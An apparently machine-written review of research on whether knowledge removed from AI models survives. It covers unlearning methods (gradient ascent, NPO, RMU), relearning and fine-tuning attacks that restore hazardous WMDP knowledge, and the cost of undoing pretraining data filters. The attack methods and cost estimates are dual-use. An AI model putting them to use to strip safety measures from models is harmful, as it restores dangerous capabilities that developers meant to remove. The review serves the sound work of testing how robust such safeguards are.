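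Textual inversion, which fits a new word while leaving the model's weights frozen, can be a more informative test. Ren and colleagues tried it with the same van Gogh paintings they had used to train their van Gogh add-on. It produced his style in Stable Diffusion but not in the art-free model. If a fitted word succeeded with 60% of models that kept a style and 5% of those that never had it, a success would multiply the odds that the style had survived by 12. The high ratings that Pham and colleagues got for erased styles with textual inversion are therefore much better evidence that some of the style remained than a similar result from fine-tuning would be.

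The van Gogh test covers only one artist, though, and Ren and colleagues show its results only as sample pictures. Their model also has a different text encoder and was trained on far fewer pictures than Stable Diffusion, so textual inversion might work badly on it for reasons unrelated to art. Using textual inversion on an ordinary object, such as a particular barn, would test this. They did teach the model a barn from seven photographs, but they used DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights.

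Tests that supply part of a picture need the same control. Lu and colleagues covered part of a picture of an erased concept and had each model fill the gap after erasure. A classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures for all seven erasure methods, compared with 78% for the original model. But the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part the model had not drawn.

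The most informative comparison would give the same paintings to an erased model and a matched model never trained on art, starting with one painting and adding more. Whatever the result, 20 paintings are easy to find for most well-known painters, and Ren and colleagues warn that keeping art out of the training data may not be enough to protect a style.

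## Recovering knowledge unlearned by language models

Language models often recover unlearned facts after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain them. In one test, models regained at least 88% of their original score on facts left out of the fine-tuning text.

### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Pre-training raises the probability π_θ(x) that the model gives to each training text x. Gradient ascent lowers it for texts in the forget domain, by minimising

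average of ln π_θ(x)

The logarithm has no lower limit. It is about −7 for an answer with a probability of one in a thousand and −14 for one in a million, so the program can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. This tends to ruin the model, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain domain, a combination called gradient difference.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO uses only rejected answers, which in this case are texts from the forget domain. If r is a text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, NPO minimises

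(2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it multiplies the push by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With β at 0.1, the push has 67% of its initial strength when the text is a thousand times less probable, and 2% when it is 10^20 times less probable. A 40-token answer reaches that point once each token is about three times less probable.

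Gradient ascent and NPO specify only what should come out of the model, so the changes can fall anywhere in the network. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, targets the internal signals instead. At a chosen layer, each token t produces a long list of numbers h(t). RMU picks a random direction u and a size c, and trains a few of the lower layers to minimise

‖h(t) − c·u‖² on the forget domain, plus α‖h(t) − h_old(t)‖² on the retain domain

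where h_old is the original model's signal and α sets how strongly the program protects the retain domain. The layers outside the trained group keep their original weights, but on the forget domain the later ones receive noise. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that RMU works much like a switch. Once the model meets a telltale word, the signals stay distorted for the rest of the text, and the model produces gibberish.

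### Ten examples

Łucki and colleagues tested RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They measured knowledge of the forget domain with the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored 64.4%. For comparison, they trained a copy of the model to refuse such questions.

| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
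|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-domain examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-domain examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| With one direction removed at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With a prefix found by computer search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

With ten examples from the retain domain, the RMU model regained 92% of the points it had lost and the NPO model regained 66%. The paper calls these examples unrelated, which is a slight overstatement because they came from general biology. The RMU model gained 31.7 points on the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions, or about 400 more correct answers. Ten examples of at most 1,024 tokens each can't have taught it those answers, so RMU had hidden the knowledge.

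The fourth row of results confirms this without any fine-tuning. The researchers found the average difference between the original and unlearned models' signals at each layer, then removed that component while the unlearned model ran. The RMU model then scored as well as the original. As with textual inversion, the weights stayed the same, so they must still have held the knowledge.

NPO resisted recovery better than RMU in all of these tests, but it also lowered the score on a general-knowledge test more, from 58.1% to 52.1%. With 1,000 examples from the retain domain, all three models still recovered fully, so NPO seems to have made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. RMU was easier to undo than plain refusal training, even though it is meant to be more thorough.

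It is less clear how far the examples can be from the forget domain. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a small number of relevant examples fully restored models unlearned with RMU-style methods, while irrelevant ones did not. It also reports that fine-tuning on one of two hazardous subjects, biology or cybersecurity, brought back the other. Biology texts can't teach cybersecurity, so unlearning must have blocked both subjects in a shared way that fine-tuning on either could undo. In the ten-example test, general biology may have been close enough to the forget domain to undo the block too.

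### Related text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text that covered the relevant subject but did not contain the answers, a method they call benign relearning. For the hazardous-knowledge test, they took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related topics, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background. They filtered out any passage that gave away an answer. They then asked the models 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10.

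In another test, the researchers made a model memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They then fine-tuned the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, gave it the first half of each of 15 passages, and measured how closely its continuations matched the book, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Original | Gradient ascent, before and after relearning | NPO, before and after relearning |
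|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-knowledge rating, Zephyr-7B | 5.92 | 1.27, then 6.20 | 1.29, then 4.97 |
| Hazardous-knowledge rating, Llama 3 8B | 3.69 | 2.41, then 4.00 | 1.38, then 3.47 |
| Match with the novel, Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.19, then 0.78 | 0.03, then 0.72 |

The ratings are the weaker evidence. Two of the relearned models scored higher than the originals, which suggests that GPT-4 gave some credit for fluent, relevant answers whether or not they were correct. The novel is a better test. Facts about Hermione can't teach a model the exact wording of a page, so that wording must have survived the unlearning.

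Hu and colleagues also tested Phi-1.5, a small model that they had trained on facts about ten fictitious authors and then made to unlearn them with 30 steps of gradient ascent. They fine-tuned it on text that mentioned one book by each author, then asked for the others. At best, the model named another book for four of the ten authors. A control model trained only on the relearning text named none. Longer fine-tuning made the results worse, because the model began to generate false titles that resembled those in the relearning text. With fewer unlearning steps, success rates rose above 70%.

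Their explanation is that gradient ascent and NPO make each word less probable but leave the associations between words in place. To test this, they trained Llama 2 on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, had it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in 100% of tests. With three appearances it did so in 23%, and with one appearance in none. Fine-tuning on lists of female names, which included neither word, restored the pair in 20% of tests, and fine-tuning on gibberish restored it in 9%.

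The format of the relearning text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that text about other people restored the forgotten facts when it had the same format as the forgotten material, while text about the right people in a different format did not. Łucki and colleagues wrote their ten examples as multiple-choice questions like the ones in the benchmark, which could help explain why so few examples restored so much of the NPO model's knowledge in their test.

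How much knowledge a model appears to recover also depends on the test format. Hu and colleagues used relearning to easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but they could not get it to complete sentences correctly. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that a prefix could restore most of an RMU model's benchmark score, but the model still could not hold a conversation. A recovered score shows that the information is in the weights, but getting the model to use it may take more work.

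### Teaching some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the erased facts and tested them on the others, to distinguish knowledge the models still stored from knowledge they learned during fine-tuning.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained and unlearned a model in that world in exactly the same way. If the unlearning really removed the date, the weights would not differ predictably between the two worlds. In symbols,

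I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the test looks for evidence that the value is above zero.

The test needs facts that don't help anyone guess one another. One of their collections pairs twentieth-century events with years: Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. The test has four steps:

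1. Check that the original model, in most experiments Llama 3 8B, knows the facts.
2. Unlearn all 785 facts, using plain sentences.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on 628 of the facts, now written as multiple-choice questions.
4. Test it on the other 157.

The release date of Pac-Man says nothing about when Juan Carlos came to the throne, so if retraining on Pac-Man and 627 other facts brings back the king's date, that is elicitation and not teaching. Retraining could also make the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, so Deeb and Roger compare it with the original model after the same retraining:

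recovery rate = (unlearned model's score on the untaught facts after retraining) / (original model's score on them after retraining)

They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Besides the years, they used WMDP questions, with near-duplicates removed, and questions from a general-knowledge exam, divided by subject to limit overlap. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three datasets. With 157 test questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, even after two runs with different test sets, but this is small compared with the gains.

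The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still 80% of the way from guessing to the original score.

Retraining recovered most of the erased years even after stronger unlearning. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's score on the retain domain, the knowledge it was meant to keep, fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

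The exception was a set of random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could erase them. Retraining recovered the birthdays after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so recovering even 35% of a near-perfect score would not be good evidence that the model had retained them.

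The birthday result is sensitive to small changes in the data, however. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the erased facts. The result changed when Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates after a reviewer's question. They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts to a model in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. If so, the many tests that teach a model facts about fictitious authors and then erase those facts overstate how robust unlearning is for knowledge from pre-training.

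A failed recovery also doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Retraining on some facts lifts a block that covers all of them, but a model could in principle block each fact separately. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly held the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some birthdays while still giving others. The score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, though this was an artificial case.

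### The same test on newer models and methods

In 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* repeated the independent-facts test on Llama 3.1 8B, using gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and two newer methods. The first, MLP Breaking with CIR, disrupts the blocks of the network that seem to store facts and filters the most common signals out of each update. The second adds a step, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Each cell in the table gives the score after unlearning, then the score on untaught facts after retraining.

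| Method | Years | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1%, then 64.0% | 25.1%, then 57.0% | 29.0%, then 69.0% |
| NPO | 27.9%, then 63.4% | 23.9%, then 57.1% | 25.9%, then 66.7% |
| RMU | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7%, then 39.4% | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% |
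| The same with MCU | 25.9%, then 30.9% | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |

Gradient ascent and NPO had hidden nearly all of the knowledge without removing it. Some scores after retraining were higher than the original model's, which is possible because the original did not get the same retraining. RMU's lower biology score could reflect partial removal, but general damage is an equally good explanation because that model's general-knowledge score had fallen from 65.1% to 45.5%.

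The two newer methods resisted recovery much better than the others. Damage to the model can't explain this, because their general-knowledge scores stayed within two points of the original. The differences between the two are less certain because the WMDP test sets are small. Each contains a fifth of the available questions, about 41 of 203 in cybersecurity and 29 of 144 in biology. Recovery from the newer methods was also limited on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, but the study did not test gradient ascent, NPO or RMU on those models.

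NPO resists relearning better when the attack is smaller. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) erased a tenth of a dataset, fine-tuned each model on a tenth of the erased part, and measured how short an opening the model then needed to reproduce the rest of an answer. RMU models rebounded sharply, while NPO models regained the least. With a new way of calculating the updates, NPO stayed close to a model that had never seen the erased data. But in the independent-facts test, which used four-fifths of the facts and up to 100 passes through them, ordinary NPO models recovered almost all the erased knowledge. NPO probably makes relearning harder but leaves most of the knowledge in place, although the two studies used different data and measures.

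Larger models also seem vulnerable to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* tested relearning on four models, including Qwen3-32B, and 16 unlearned versions regained more than five points. On three of the models, the versions made with the methods that looked best before relearning regained the most. A version of Zephyr-7B erased by gradient ascent regained 16.5 points on the forget domain, but this gain is easy to misread because the fine-tuning also partly repaired a broken model, raising its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%.

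Some newer results don't show whether a model recovered hidden knowledge or learned it again. *BLADE* (2026) reports that unlearning by its own method and by PDU, another recent method, weakened after a single training pass through the whole forget set. Since that set contains the answers, the models may have relearned them from it.

### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions, called components, along which these lists vary and ranks them from most variation to least. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that a few dominant components account for nearly all the variation across texts on the topic to be unlearned. Unlearning mostly changed those components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in them, but much less of the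 change in the minor components.

The study derives a formula for this from a simplified model of training:

share of the change reversed along component k ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ_k²T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the signals along that component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component, they reverse only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance, where reaching 90% would take 1,000 steps. MCU therefore removes the dominant components from the calculation before unlearning, so that most of the change falls on the minor ones.

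Dominant components carry what many texts have in common, such as being about history. If unlearning distorts that shared signal, any history text can help repair it. This would explain why 628 facts bring back 157 others, and why ten passages of general biology can restore hundreds of answers. Minor components carry details specific to individual texts, and one text is little help in repairing the signals for another.

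That last point is also a reason for caution about MCU. If MCU blocks each fact separately, it would pass the independent-facts test even with all the facts still in the weights, the weakness Deeb and Roger describe. The study also tried a stronger attack, which used the original model to guide the repair of the unlearned model's signals. The cybersecurity score on untaught facts rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU, compared with 25.2% to 58.6% for gradient ascent. But this attack, too, repaired the signals only for the taught facts. MCU has made the knowledge much harder to recover from related facts, but whether it has removed any of that knowledge is still an open question.

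### A network small enough to read

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by using networks small enough for the researchers to find a concept in the weights. A typical network receives 16 yes/no inputs, divided into four groups of four, and should answer yes if every input in at least one group is yes. Each group, called a clause, represents a concept. After training, some neurons have large weights on exactly the inputs that make up a clause, so the researchers can see where the network stores that clause.

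The researchers erased a clause in three ways: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only data without the target clause. The researchers adjusted each method in one standard setting until the network never recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.

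They then fine-tuned the erased networks on examples of the target clause, on the full original data, or on only examples of the other clauses. The table shows the median number of training rounds before a network again recognised at least 80% of cases of the target clause, up to a limit of 60 rounds. In these networks, no two clauses shared an input.

| Erasure method | Target data | All data | Unrelated data |
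|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The difference comes from how much each method changed the weights. On a scale where 0 means two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles, gradient ascent moved the target clause's weights by at most 0.002, and the task vector moved them by at most 0.017. Both methods hid the clause with a tiny adjustment and left its encoding intact. In the distilled networks the distance was about 1, so nothing of the old encoding remained.

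Unrelated data worked better when the clauses had some inputs in common. The share of gradient-ascent networks that never recovered fell from 54% to 17%, and every task-vector network recovered, in a median of six rounds. Distilled networks still failed in 94% of runs.

Kodama and colleagues also checked whether unrelated data restored the clause by accident, because the weights were already close to their old values and random changes might return them. They measured what share of each neuron's movement during fine-tuning lay along the line on which the erasure had moved it. After task-vector erasure, the average was at least 96%, whereas random movement in so few dimensions would give roughly 30% to 40%. Fine-tuning on other clauses was therefore retracing the erasure. This resembles the dominant components in large models, where repairing what the texts share also restores what is specific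 to each.

The recovery times are based only on how often the network outputs yes when the target clause is true, so a network that always output yes would count as recovered. Training only on examples of the target clause encourages this. That may explain why distilled networks "recovered" with target data but not with the full data, which presumably also included cases where the right answer was no. The distances between the weights don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that gradient ascent and the task vector suppressed the clause while distillation removed it.

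A network with two layers and a few dozen inputs is much simpler than a language model, and nobody can yet read a fact from Llama's weights in this way. Distillation also differs in kind from the other two remedies. The distilled network never had examples of the target clause, so the developer in effect withheld the concept from a new network instead of erasing it from the old one.

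## Relearning subjects filtered out of training data

When a developer filters a subject out of the training data, the model has little knowledge of it to recover, so fine-tuning has to teach the subject. This takes more text than undoing an erasure, but in the largest tests described here, the computation for one fine-tuning run cost less than $100.

### Filtering documents or tokens

A document filter scores each document by how closely it relates to the forget domain, and the developer drops every document above a chosen score. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, out of a collection of educational web pages. Their classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine, so the filter also discarded a lot of non-medical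 text. It missed medical text too, since about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens. A page about growing lettuce may have one sentence about food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole page.

A token filter labels each token separately, and a developer can use the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text, but training ignores the model's errors in predicting them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them to predict nearby words. Removal also ignores those errors, but it replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, which prevents this learning but leaves gaps in the sentences. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

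A model can learn some of a subject from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Both kinds of filter depend on their labels. Rathi and Radford's classifier flags text that contains medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as text that improves a model's medical ability. They also had to define medicine, and they included virology and neurology but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. When they flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but this reduces the model's other abilities. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

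In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering when half the training data had no labels and the filter treated that half as harmless. On the subjects they had tried to remove, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

A filter with a low error rate can still let through a lot of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology filter that caught 98% of the relevant documents, although only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. If 1% of a 500-billion-token collection is about a subject, a filter that misses 2% of that text leaves 100 million tokens of it. The missed documents are probably less informative, because the filter catches the obvious cases.

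### Deep Ignorance

That biology filter comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered biology related to biological threats out of the training data and tested the models on questions from WMDP.

The filter first searched documents for terms from a list that another language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to drop. The strong version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak version used the classifier in the final phase, where it dropped 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation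 used for training, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through the same 24,453 documents, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after training.

A second test gives better evidence that the knowledge was missing. Training on unrelated text has restored suppressed knowledge in many erased models, but it can't supply facts that a model never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the training quickly undid circuit breaking, an erasure method that redirects a model's internal signals on the forget domain, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the filtered subject.

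The models were weak by the standards of their time. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on WMDP. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested their own models without showing them the choices.

The 46% also matters for the unlearning results. After fine-tuning on a few multiple-choice examples, the NPO model that Łucki and colleagues tested scored 47% to 53%, which a model could nearly match just by learning to prefer long answers. Their RMU model scored above 60%, so it must have recovered real knowledge.

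### The price of computation and the price of data

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two H200 processors, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four runs, or roughly 10 processor-hours per run at $5 an hour. The amount of computation needed supports this reading. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens require about 12.6 billion billion operations. An H200 running at about a third of its top speed would need roughly 10 hours.

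Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. However, they treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as the longest attack that their models resisted. An attack of that length costs $50 and may not fully restore performance.

O'Brien and colleagues agree that computation is a low barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run a few thousand more. They argue that good fine-tuning data may be the real bottleneck, noting that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. Part of that money went to test questions, which fine-tuning doesn't require. They guess that a good set of fine-tuning documents would take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. They also say that nobody has measured how the effort put into such a dataset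 affects the result.

If they are right, data could cost hundreds of times as much as computation. But that cost protects a subject only while data about it is scarce. Medical papers and protein sequences are free to download, and a scarce dataset could become just as easy to get once somebody publishes it.

### A 7,000-fold loss of efficiency

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, built much like GPT-2, on filtered and unfiltered data. They measured medical ability by how well each model predicted the text of medical papers from PubMed. For their largest model, removing individual tokens made training 7,000 times less efficient at producing this ability, compared with about 30 times for filtering out whole documents.

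To calculate this, they took the filtered model's loss on medical text (its average prediction error) and asked how little computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

slowdown = (computation spent on the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss)

Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more training text, so training computation grows roughly with the square of model size. Their filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation, which would have about 22 million weights. The smallest unfiltered model they describe has 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending their curve beyond the models they trained. The exact figure deserves less trust than the large difference between the two kinds of filter.

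The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Scores in science subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably.

Restoring the medical knowledge took more fine-tuning after token removal than after the other methods, but not thousands of times more. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of PubMed text their models with 1.8 billion weights needed before they matched the unfiltered one. Models erased with RMU needed the fewest. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many, those with loss masking three times as many, and those with token removal 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, token removal looked about 230 times as effective as document filtering (7,000 against 30), but measured by the fine-tuning needed,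 it was about nine times as effective.

Part of the explanation is that a modest difference in loss can correspond to an enormous difference in computation. A model's loss L falls slowly as computation C grows, roughly as L ∝ C^(−α) with a small α. It follows that

slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

If α is 0.05, for example, a filtered model whose medical loss is 1.56 times the unfiltered model's has a slowdown of about 7,000. Fine-tuning only has to close the gap in loss.

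Fine-tuning on medical text can also close the gap more efficiently than ordinary training. The slowdown is measured for training on a general collection of text, where most of the computation goes toward learning grammar, history and other non-medical material. A filtered model has already learned all that, and every token of the fine-tuning text is about medicine.

A model's starting loss is a poor predictor of how many tokens it needs to relearn a subject. The model erased with RMU began with about three times the medical loss of the token-removal model, but it needed the fewest tokens to recover. Its loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, as one would expect if the knowledge was still there.

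*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures relearning in tokens, using filtered models as a comparison for a method that suppresses a subject during pretraining. After document filtering, a model with 1.03 billion weights needed 100,000 tokens of PubMed text to match the unfiltered model. After token filtering, it needed 230,000, which is about one 90,000th of its original training text. By the same arithmetic as before, training on 230,000 tokens would take one H100 processor about four seconds, not counting the time to load the model or find good settings.

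### Proteins

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. These models are a useful comparison because all sizes trained on the same 315 billion tokens. They learn by guessing hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. The researchers filtered out viral proteins, which made up 0.9% of the sequences. A stricter filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.8%.

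The ordinary filter lowered the probability that the model gave to the right amino acid in a viral protein by an average of 0.6% in the smallest model, 7% in the model with 150 million weights, and 16% in the one with 3 billion. In the 3-billion-weight model, the stricter filter lowered it by about 23%. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. The ordinary filter also made the two largest models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but had no clear effect on the smaller ones. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between sizes are uncertain.

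The filter had much less effect on most virus families than these averages suggest. At 3 billion weights, about 77.5% of the total increase in loss came from a single family. The unfiltered model predicted this family better than any other, so there was more learning for the filter to prevent.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored average performance at every model size. It cost the most, $47 to $79, for the 3-billion-weight model with the stricter filter. It also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the performance they regained.

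### Does size help?

Larger models need a smaller share of the original training to relearn a filtered subject in Rathi and Radford's study, but a larger share in the protein study. The disagreement matters because filtering becomes more attractive as AI improves if it gives larger models stronger protection.

Both studies report fine-tuning tokens as a share of training data, and much of the difference between their results comes from that denominator. Rathi and Radford trained their largest model on about 30 times as much text as their smallest. If both had needed the same number of fine-tuning tokens, the largest model's share would have been about a thirtieth of the smallest's. In the protein study, every model had the same amount of training data, so the share can change only if the number of fine-tuning tokens does.

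Glarou and Jaggi used nearly the same approach as Rathi and Radford and published the token counts, so we can separate the two effects. They trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The protein figures in the table are for the stricter filter and the group of proteins that took longest to recover, with steps converted to tokens.

| Model | Original training tokens | Tokens to recover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
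| Text, 113 million weights, document filter | 2.3 billion | 130,000 | 0.006% |
| Text, 1.03 billion weights, document filter | 20.6 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Text, 113 million weights, token filter | 2.3 billion | 160,000 | 0.007% |
| Text, 1.03 billion weights, token filter | 20.6 billion | 230,000 | 0.001% |
| Proteins, 35 million weights | 315 billion | under 131 million | under 0.04% |
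| Proteins, 150 million weights | 315 billion | 262 to 393 million | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| Proteins, 650 million weights | 315 billion | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| Proteins, 3 billion weights | 315 billion | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% |

With token filtering, the larger text model needed 44% more tokens than the smaller one, but the share of original training this represented still fell to about a sixth. Fine-tuning can therefore become more expensive even as that share falls, because the person doing it pays for the total tokens and computation used.

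The way of dividing doesn't fully explain the difference, because the token counts also rose much more in the protein study. They grew at least sevenfold between 35 million and 650 million weights. The ranges at 650 million and 3 billion weights overlap, so it's unclear whether the count kept rising on this measure. The largest model's range is so wide because Maiwald and colleagues tested it at only four points during fine-tuning. For predicting the effects of mutations, the count probably did rise, from between 131 and 262 million tokens at 650 million weights to between 262 and 393 million at 3 billion.

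A likely reason is that the gap left by filtering grew faster in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step but had a larger gap to close, and that the second effect was stronger. The text models fit this pattern. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests on medical questions, the gap left by document filtering stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, and the number of tokens needed fell slightly. With token filtering, the gap grew by about a quarter and the number of tokens needed rose.

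Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap can grow. A small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do without the filtered text. As models and their training data grow, more of the improvement on virology, for example, has to come from virology texts. Their models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and filtering affected the larger ones more. When they fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, the larger models also recovered less. They note that half a million tokens is a smaller share of a larger model's training, but an attacker has to find the same amount of text.

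Relearning a filtered subject takes more computation in larger models, both text and protein, because they do more arithmetic for each token. Going from 113 million to 1.03 billion weights raised the computation needed to undo a document filter about sevenfold, but only from a fraction of a second of processor time to about two seconds. None of these studies tested a model with more than 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter.

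### What counts as recovery

The number of tokens needed ranges from 100,000 to about a billion, mainly because the studies ask for different things.

| Study | Filtered subject | Test of recovery | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Predicts PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model | 100,000 to 230,000 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Predicts Wikipedia's biology articles as well as the unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million |
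| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology (WMDP) | Answers questions | resisted up to 305 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Predicts viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model | up to 1.31 billion |

A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a short book, and a model can't have learned medicine from that. The filtered model probably learned the style of PubMed papers, which use set phrases, standard sections and a dense way of reporting numbers. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine mostly from educational web pages and wasn't fine-tuned on PubMed, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning this style, while still knowing less medicine. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their unlearning tests by giving the original model the same retraining, and the filtering studies could do the same.

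The model in Shilov and colleagues' test could benefit less from this shortcut. It had 254 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles, so it had already learned how Wikipedia articles are written but lacked the biology. It needed 85 million tokens to match the unfiltered model, or 92 million when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model whose biology had been erased with RMU needed 13 million. The models and training settings also differed from Glarou and Jaggi's in other ways, so style may not account for the whole difference between the two studies.

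Maiwald and colleagues' measure is also an average, and scores on some individual tests had not fully recovered by the end of fine-tuning. But to check whether the recovered model was equivalent to the unfiltered one, they gave both the same further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, and the two models then performed almost identically. No one has done a comparable check for the 100,000-token result, which is better read as the amount of text needed to make a model fluent in medical prose.

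### Why a subject takes more than a style

Ren and colleagues used about 20 paintings to teach a painter's style to an image generator trained without art. A style is a single pattern that appears in every example, so each painting helps the generator learn the same thing, which it can then apply to any new picture. In the text experiments, the closest equivalent to a style may be fluency in medical prose.

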